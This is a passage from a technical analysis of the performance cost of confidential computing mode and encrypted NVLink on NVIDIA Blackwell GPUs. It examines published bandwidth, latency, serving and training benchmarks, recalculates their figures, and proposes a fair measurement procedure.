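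The timing method casts some doubt on these bandwidths. nvbandwidth times its copies with CUDA events, timestamps the GPU records between operations. Asad and Grunseid warn that event timing is unreliable in CC mode and can return negative durations. They write that they used other clocks, but unmodified nvbandwidth uses event timing.

A second measurement makes a large timing error unlikely. Verma and Drean found that large transfers on eight B300s kept 89% of their ordinary bandwidth in CC mode, which agrees with the copy-engine results. On eight H200s, whose NVLink traffic is plaintext, large transfers kept 94%, so some of the loss on Blackwell may have other causes than link encryption. If those causes also took 6% on the B300s, encryption would account for only about 5% more. This estimate is rough because it compares two hardware generations and Verma and Drean don't say which kind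 of transfer they timed.

By these results, the claim in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that encryption runs at "(near) line speeds" is fair for block copies but optimistic for compute units. NVIDIA has published no bandwidth figures with encryption on and off, and its benchmark in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers only serving.

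Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s with encryption on, but they made no unencrypted run, so the overhead is unknown. The 764 GB/s above is not a suitable baseline because it comes from a different GPU model, a different server and probably a different tool, so the one-third difference between the two figures can't be attributed to encryption.

### Collectives lose more than the paper states

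Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both collectives, but their bandwidth figures give 16% for all-reduce and 13% for all-to-all. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values would give 15% and 12%. They argue that collectives lose less than single transfers because pipelining hides part of the overhead. But with the corrected figures, an all-reduce loses more than a copy-engine transfer and slightly less than a transfer by the compute units, as expected for an operation that compute units carry out.

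The paper does not give the message sizes. An all-reduce at 185 GB/s is slow for GPUs that exchange over 700 GB/s in pairs, so the test probably included small messages. NVIDIA's nccl-tests, which the researchers used, prints an average over all sizes at the end of a run, and the published figures may be these averages. Without the sizes, readers cannot check the paper's claim that encryption adds a roughly constant overhead per byte.

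The all-reduce comparison may also reflect the loss of SHARP, which does the addition inside the switches and is unavailable in CC mode on Blackwell. NVIDIA says its NCCL library uses SHARP by default wherever the hardware supports it, so the ordinary run may have had this advantage.

A calculation suggests that losing SHARP does not explain much of the measured 16% loss in all-reduce speed. In a ring of four GPUs, each GPU sends 1.5 times the size of its data. With SHARP it sends 1.25 times, made up of one full copy for the switch to add and a quarter of the finished sums for the switch to distribute. Losing SHARP alone would slow large all-reduces by about 17%, and encryption would bring the total loss to between 27 and 32%, well above the measured 16%. All-to-all sends different data to every GPU and gains nothing from SHARP, so its 13% loss is a better measure of how much encryption slows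 the link.

### Where the 11 microseconds come from

The cipher is too fast to explain the delay on short writes. In the academic design described earlier, the full AES-GCM operation took 40 clock cycles, or about 27 nanoseconds at 1.5 GHz. Encrypting and decrypting would together add roughly 50 nanoseconds, and the measured delay is about 200 times that.

The H200s, which are Hopper GPUs and did not encrypt their links, provide stronger evidence. Verma and Drean found that in CC mode, exchanges of up to 1 MB took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on the B300s and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200s, so most of the delay must have a cause other than link encryption. They attribute it to work that NVIDIA's closed firmware does for every operation between GPUs, and they expect it to be hard to remove in software.

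The delay may also occur when the CPU submits the operation. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting any work to a single B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in CC mode, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. That is close to the 10.8 microseconds added to a short write. If this is the cause, software can avoid most of the delay with CUDA graphs, which record a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replay it with one command.

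The serving tests favour this second explanation. With CUDA graphs, an eight-GPU server handling one request at a time produced 173 tokens per second in ordinary mode, or one every 5.8 milliseconds, and was no slower in CC mode. If the model needed 100 all-reduces per token and each took 10.8 microseconds longer, every token would have taken about 19% longer. The estimated noise in a single run was about two percentage points, so a 19% slowdown would have been visible. Fixed delays on the link itself must therefore be much shorter than 10 microseconds, at least for the all-reduce method this server used.

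The ordinary baseline of 3.7 microseconds looks reasonable. In the forum thread *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, a user who had tuned an eight-byte all-reduce on eight B200s reported a best time of about 3 microseconds, compared with 2.3 on H200s. Blackwell was slightly slower for tiny messages even without confidential computing.

For a program that submits every transfer separately, the delay matters more than the lost bandwidth up to surprisingly large sizes. The time for one write is roughly

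fixed delay + size ÷ bandwidth

Based on the copy-engine write figures, a 16 KB transfer takes 3.9 times as long in CC mode, a 16 MB transfer 1.5 times and a 1 GB transfer 1.13 times. The fixed delay and the lower bandwidth add equal amounts of time at about 68 MB. Testing only large blocks therefore misses the delay, while testing only tiny messages greatly overstates the slowdown for bulk data.

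### A long prompt on eight GPUs

Take the earlier 80-layer model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Each token has 8,192 activations of two bytes, so one all-reduce covers

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 134 MB

In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 times that amount, or 235 MB, per all-reduce. With two all-reduces per layer, the prompt needs 160, so each GPU sends 37.6 GB in total. This takes 49 milliseconds at 764 GB/s and 56 milliseconds at the encrypted rate of 673 GB/s. The difference is larger when calculated from the compute units' reading speeds, which give 48 milliseconds without encryption and 59 with it.

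Generating one more token requires the same number of all-reduces but hardly any data:

| | 8,192-token prompt | One generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Data in one all-reduce | 134 MB | 16 KB |
| Data each GPU sends in total | 37.6 GB | 4.6 MB |
| Time on the link, plaintext | 49 ms | 6.0 µs |
| Time on the link, encrypted | 56 ms | 6.8 µs |
| Added delay if the CPU submits every all-reduce separately | 1.7 ms | 1.7 ms |

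During prompt processing, lower bandwidth adds more time than the fixed delay. During generation, lower bandwidth adds less than a microsecond per token, so the slowdown depends almost entirely on whether the software avoids the fixed delay. These times assume that the GPUs reach their pairwise speeds during an all-reduce. They also don't account for computation that can overlap with transfers, so a user would often notice less than the full difference.

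An ordinary server could take less than 49 milliseconds by using SHARP. Each GPU would then send 1.125 times its data instead of 1.75 times, or 24.2 GB for the whole prompt, which takes about 32 milliseconds at the same link speed. Moving from there to CC mode would add 17 milliseconds from losing SHARP and 7 from encryption. These are ideal figures that no one has measured, but they suggest that losing this switch function can slow large all-reduces more than encryption does.

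### How to repeat the measurement

A fair test changes only the confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid describe most of the precautions below, and the rest follow from gaps in the published results.

1. Use the same server, GPUs, driver and disk contents for both runs. Run the baseline in an ordinary virtual machine, not directly on the host, so that the overhead of virtualization doesn't count as encryption. Keep CPU pinning and GPU clocks the same.
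2. Reboot before every run. Earlier programs can leave a GPU in CC mode in a bad state, in which it reports full utilization but works slowly. One early test showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%.
3. Confirm that the CVM reports NVLink encryption and that every GPU has 18 working links in both runs. Otherwise, the test may measure a fallback path.
4. Do not use CUDA event timers. The GPU's global timer register works in CC mode, and so does the CPU's clock if the test is long enough. A thousand copies of 1 GB at 690 GB/s take about 1.45 seconds, so an error of 100 microseconds would not matter.
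5. Test sizes from a few bytes to at least 1 GB, and publish the result for each size. nvbandwidth uses 64 MiB blocks unless the user changes the `--bufferSize` option. The sweep should include 16 KB and 128 MiB, the sizes of the all-reduces in the example above.
6. Run the ordinary all-reduce twice, once with the default settings and once with `NCCL_NVLS_ENABLE=0`, which turns SHARP off. The difference between the two ordinary runs shows what SHARP contributes. The difference between the second one and the encrypted run is a better estimate of encryption.
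7. Time small all-reduces both as separate submissions and inside a CUDA graph. If the delay nearly disappears in the graph, it comes from submitting work. If it stays, Verma and Drean's explanation is more likely.
8. Alternate between the two modes and repeat each at least five times, so that a slow drift in temperature or clocks does not look like an effect of encryption. Report the median and the spread.

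Profilers are of little help, as on Hopper. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems starts in CC mode but disables its tracing of GPU work to keep protected data from leaking. Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPUs in a debug mode to time individual submissions. That mode adds overhead, so they measured speed in separate runs.

Testing pairs of GPUs is also not enough for a server that will run large models. nvbandwidth's pairwise tests leave the other GPUs idle, so they cannot show whether encrypted transfers slow down further when all eight GPUs send at once. A complete test would run all-reduce and all-to-all on two, four and eight GPUs, with the message sizes stated. Nobody has published such results for encrypted NVLink.

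## What encryption costs in serving and training

Confidential computing (CC) mode lowers the throughput of large models by up to about 8% on a well-tuned server with typical requests. The loss reaches 14% with short answers and ranges from about 10% to 32% in training. Link encryption probably causes only a small part of these losses.

CC mode slows a multi-GPU server because encrypted NVLink carries less data per second, the CPU takes longer to send commands and copy data to the GPUs, and the switches no longer offer multicast or SHARP, which adds up data from the GPUs inside the switch. Published results compare a confidential server with an ordinary one, so each figure combines all of these slowdowns.

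### How much a slower link can add

Suppose a step, such as generating one token or training on one batch, takes time T on an ordinary server. For a share f of that time, the GPUs do nothing except wait for data from each other. If encryption reduces the link's bandwidth to a fraction r, only this waiting time grows:

new time = (1 − f)T + fT/r

The step therefore becomes longer by a fraction

f(1/r − 1)

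In the all-reduce test on B200s, encrypted transfers ran at about 0.84 times the unencrypted speed (r ≈ 0.84), so they took about 19% longer. If GPUs wait for data 20% of the time, the step takes about 4% longer (0.2 × 0.19).

Since f cannot exceed 1, the formula also implies that encryption at this r cannot lengthen a step by more than 19% or lower throughput by more than 16%. The worst bandwidth loss in the link tests, 18% for transfers by compute units, raises those limits to 22% and 18%. A larger slowdown must have another cause. For a smaller slowdown, one can calculate the f at which encryption would account for it and judge whether that value is plausible.

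### Subtracting the cost of slower commands

Tests on a single GPU involve no NVLink traffic, so they isolate the effect of slower commands and copies. Yin and Wang ran four models on one B300 with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and throughput fell by 13 to 28%.

Much of that loss comes from the small copy that the CPU makes after each generation step to read back the new tokens. On an ordinary server, this copy runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step. In CC mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish before it can continue, which leaves the GPU idle.

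Software can avoid most of this loss. Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapped scheduling with `--no-async-scheduling`, which raised one model's confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining loss at about 1% relative to an ordinary server using the same slower setting. An ordinary server with default settings reached 4,522 tokens per second, so a customer moving to CC mode would still lose 9%.

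A better remedy is to run the blocked copy on a separate CPU thread. Asad and Grunseid tested a version of the serving program SGLang that does this. It lost at most 0.6% with a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200, using 1,024-token prompts and up to 32 requests at once. Unpatched SGLang had lost 34 to 39% with a much smaller model.

Commands become slower still in a CVM with several Blackwell GPUs, so the difference between an eight-GPU loss and a single-GPU loss can't all be attributed to NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs, compared with 16 on one GPU in CC mode and 3.5 in ordinary mode. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead doubled between one and several GPUs on Blackwell, though not on Hopper. A fairer control, which neither group ran, would be to run eight separate copies of a small model, one per GPU, inside the eight-GPU CVM.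 The copies would not use NVLink, but their commands would be as slow as those of a real multi-GPU server.

### Serving a model on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid's most careful result is for MiniMax-M2.7, the 229-billion-parameter model, under tensor parallelism on eight B200s. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. The median throughput loss was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, with five runs per mode in each. On four GPUs, it was 1.5%.

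Most of their other serving figures come from single runs, which they estimate are accurate to about two percentage points. For example, the same eight-GPU workload lost 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another.

The loss fell as answers got longer, from 14.4% with 256 tokens to 10.1% with 512 and 7.0% with 1,024. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the encrypted all-reduces during prompt processing. A longer answer spreads that overhead over more generation steps, which barely use the link.

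The numbers fit only half of this explanation. At 256 tokens per answer, 32 answers took 4.8 seconds in ordinary mode and 5.6 in CC mode. At 512 tokens, they took 7.1 and 7.9 seconds. CC mode added about 0.8 seconds in both cases, or 25 milliseconds per answer, so each request does seem to have a fixed delay. The last column of the table assumes that this delay is always 25 milliseconds.

| Requests at once | Prompt and answer length, in tokens | Measured loss | Loss if each answer takes 25 ms longer |
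|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 and 256 | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 32 | 1,024 and 512 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 32 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 2.8 to 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1,024 and 2,048 | −2.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 1,024 and 2,048 | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 64 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 128 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 4,096 and 1,024 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 16 | 32,768 and 2,048 | −0.4% | 1.4% |

A single fixed overhead per answer fits the whole table about as closely as the noise allows. It also explains why the loss rises with the number of requests, since a busier server starts more answers per second and incurs the overhead more often.

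The delay from encrypting prompt traffic, by contrast, should grow with the length of the prompt. The 32,768-token prompts in the last row are 32 times as long as most of the others. If the 25 milliseconds came from encrypting prompt traffic, each of those requests would have taken 0.8 seconds longer, and the 28-second run would have taken about 13 seconds longer, but its time did not increase.

The amounts of data are also too small to explain the 25 milliseconds. In the earlier 80-layer example, encryption added 7 to 11 milliseconds to an 8,192-token prompt, or about 1 millisecond per 1,024 tokens. Losing SHARP would add about 2 milliseconds more, which leaves more than 20 unexplained. MiniMax-M2.7 probably also exchanges less data than the example, because it uses only 6 billion parameters per token.

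Slow commands are a more likely cause. The 25 milliseconds correspond to roughly 900 launches at the eight-GPU rate, a plausible number for starting a request and running its prompt through every layer. This is a guess, because nobody has counted the launches.

Asad and Grunseid found that GPU utilization was higher in CC mode wherever throughput was lower, and they take this as further evidence that the GPUs were busy encrypting. But dedicated circuits do the encryption, and the usual utilization metric counts a GPU as busy whenever a program is running on it, even if that program is waiting for data from another GPU.

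### Why one request at a time shows no loss

With a single request, the loss of link bandwidth has a negligible effect. In the 80-layer example, the data for one token spends about 6 microseconds on the link, while the real server took 5.8 milliseconds per token, so f is about 0.1%.

The extra 11 microseconds per short write largely disappear too, because a CUDA graph replaces the separate submissions with one command. The server's all-reduce program could also read the other GPUs' memory directly, without going through the CPU.

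The delay returns with less suitable software. When Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 118% with one request. It rose by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts, because each step did more useful work for the same number of commands.

vLLM also uses CUDA graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer. For a smaller model on one GPU, Asad and Grunseid attributed vLLM's slowdown to about 185 commands per step. At 31 microseconds each, 185 commands take 5.7 milliseconds, about as long as the patched SGLang server needed for a complete token.

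### Training loses more than encryption can explain

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models of their own on eight B200s, and they attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted collectives. The last column shows the share of each step that the GPUs would have to spend waiting for data if this explanation were correct. The calculation uses an r of 0.84 for the dense model, whose main collective is the all-reduce, and 0.87 for the mixture-of-experts model, which relies on all-to-all exchanges.

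| Training run | Ordinary step | Step in CC mode | Increase | Share of waiting needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 70% |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 127% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 74% |

The 8-bit run rules out the explanation, at least at the bandwidths the paper reports, because waiting would have to take up 127% of a step. The paper attributes the greater loss in 8-bit training to encryption having a larger effect on a shorter step, but the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit one even in ordinary mode. Perhaps the 8-bit method launches many extra small programs to rescale numbers, which would take longer when commands are slow.

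For the 16-bit run, 70% is possible in principle but far too high on a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the reported 627 trillion operations per second are per GPU, as is usual, a step covered about 284,000 tokens. The paper does not describe the model's layers, but 50 layers with 8,192 activations per token would give about the right size. Each layer needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a ring of eight, each GPU then sends

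284,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes × 200 × 1.75 ≈ 1.6 TB

per step. That takes 2.1 seconds at the ordinary link speed, or 15% of the step, even if none of it overlaps with computation.

The same traffic takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds longer at encrypted speeds, but the measured training step grew by 1.85 seconds. If the ordinary run used SHARP, losing it would add as much as 0.8 seconds. Slow commands could account for the rest, since about 25,000 slowed launches would add 0.7 seconds and a step this large could easily contain more. A model that recomputes activations during the backward pass would send more data than estimated here, but not several times more.

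Verma and Drean provide independent evidence from GPUs with plaintext links. They fine-tuned one model on eight H200s and another on eight B300s, using both full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

| Method | H200, plaintext NVLink | B300, encrypted NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.0% lower throughput | 21.0% lower throughput |
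| LoRA | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Link encryption cannot have caused any of the loss on the H200s. The comparison between generations is loose because the models also differ (Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion). LoRA computes gradients for far fewer weights, so it should have less gradient traffic to encrypt, but it lost more in both cases. Verma and Drean explain that LoRA does less computation per step, while the CPU still has to issue much the same commands.

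### What losing multicast costs

The most alarming figure for Blackwell is a 61% drop in performance when SGLang served Qwen3.5-397B. gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* attributes the drop to the loss of multicast and cites a GitHub bug report from the cloud provider Verda. The article is machine-written and does not reproduce the bug report or give the exact GPU, the number of requests, the software version or the set-up used for comparison. The figure is worth following up, but it is not reliable enough for an operator to plan with.

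Losing multicast is unlikely to explain such a drop through bandwidth alone. In an ideal all-reduce on eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.125 times its data with SHARP and 1.75 times in a ring. Encryption slows the ring further, so the operation takes

1.75 ÷ 1.125 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.85

times as long. Even a server that did nothing except large all-reduces would lose only 46% of its throughput. Small all-reduces could lose more, because a ring of eight needs 14 steps where a multicast method needs one or two.

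A software fallback is a more plausible explanation. Some fast GPU programs require multicast even though they gain little from it. When they can't run, the serving software replaces one combined operation with several slower ones, each launched separately. Verma and Drean's unmodified vLLM server lost 48 to 57% of its throughput with one to four requests, which is not far from Verda's figure.

NVIDIA's own benchmark used the same model on B300s and found much smaller losses:

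| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

All answers were 1,024 tokens long. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of ordinary performance, but the average across the table is about 96%. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, but it does not include that in its results. It also does not state how many GPUs shared the model.

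The ordinary server in NVIDIA's comparison probably lacked one use of multicast, because NVIDIA ran it without `--enable-symm-mem`. This SGLang option for symmetric memory lays out communication buffers the same way on every GPU, so that NCCL can use faster methods, including some based on multicast. Multicast is still possible without the option, since NCCL can use SHARP for ordinary buffers and other GPU programs can set up multicast themselves. NVIDIA does not say whether the server used multicast in these ways. A customer whose ordinary server uses the option could lose more than the table shows.

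According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA changed SGLang so that a combined operation uses ordinary shared GPU memory instead of multicast. NVIDIA lists this workaround in the benchmark set-up for its confidential server. The change contradicts gentic.news's prediction that no software patch could help. If Verda ran an unpatched version, the change may remove most of the 61%, but the article mentions no retest.

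Newer results may exist. NVIDIA's *NVLink*, an index of the company's technical posts, lists one from 22 September 2026 on confidential inference in production.

None of these tests isolates multicast. The method described earlier for all-reduces adds a second ordinary run with SHARP turned off. It would also work for a whole server if the operator turned off every other use of multicast in that run.

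### Choices that lower the cost

The serving software makes the largest difference. Before renting more GPUs, an operator should check that the software copies tokens back on a separate thread, records as much of each step as possible in CUDA graphs, and has replacements for programs that need multicast. Verma and Drean measured losses as low as 1% with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving program. Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines for vLLM that moves the copy to another thread. With 512 requests on one B300, the patch raised throughput from 83% to 92% of the ordinary level. This closes about half of the gap, although they describe it as closing up to 92%.

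Speculative decoding, in which a server guesses several tokens and then checks them together, normally speeds up generation. But it requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU, so it needs to be retested in CC mode. Verma and Drean found that it raised CC mode's overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

Splitting a model over fewer GPUs also reduces the relative slowdown. On eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 kept 46% of its ordinary throughput with one request when split eight ways, and 59% when split four ways. With 128 requests, the figures were 68% and 73%. Verma and Drean attribute the difference to the additional exchanges between GPUs in a wider split. A wider split also finishes each step sooner on an ordinary server, so the same fixed delays slow it by a larger proportion.

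Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of splitting it across eight. Two four-GPU copies on one server, with 32 requests each, would produce about 4,840 tokens per second in CC mode if they did not slow each other down, compared with 3,943 for one eight-GPU copy with 64 requests. This 23% gain would be far larger than any throughput lost to encryption here, but it requires enough memory for two sets of weights.

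Expert and data parallelism avoid the all-reduces that tensor parallelism needs in every layer. Asad and Grunseid compared the two approaches with 32 requests, 256-token answers and increasingly long prompts:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split over two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
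| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The models, number formats and number of GPUs (four and eight) differ as well as the parallelism, although they write that only the parallelism does. The trends are still informative. For Qwen, 32 answers took roughly a second longer in CC mode whatever the prompt length, which again looks like a fixed delay. For MiniMax, the added time grew with the amount of prompt data, from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds. That increase is several times what the loss of link bandwidth would explain, and the eight-way test with 32,768-token prompts showed no such effect. That test used CUDA graphs for prompt processing and this one did not, so slow commands may be involved again.

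There is a reasonable but unproven case for avoiding tensor parallelism with long prompts. Expert parallelism reveals more than tensor parallelism does through the destinations of its packets, so a customer worried about traffic analysis may prefer tensor parallelism despite a few per cent more overhead.

Operators can estimate the performance loss from the length of a service's answers. A service that writes reports or code should lose a few per cent. One that reads a page and returns a short label starts far more requests for the same number of tokens, so it could lose more than the 14% measured with 256-token answers. Its operator should benchmark it with its own requests before setting a price.

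In training, larger batches give the GPUs more work per command. Full fine-tuning lost a smaller share of its performance than LoRA did, although LoRA may still be cheaper overall. Asad and Grunseid's dense model trained faster in 16-bit than in 8-bit with CC mode on and off. With it on, each step took 15.8 seconds in 16-bit and 18.0 seconds in 8-bit.
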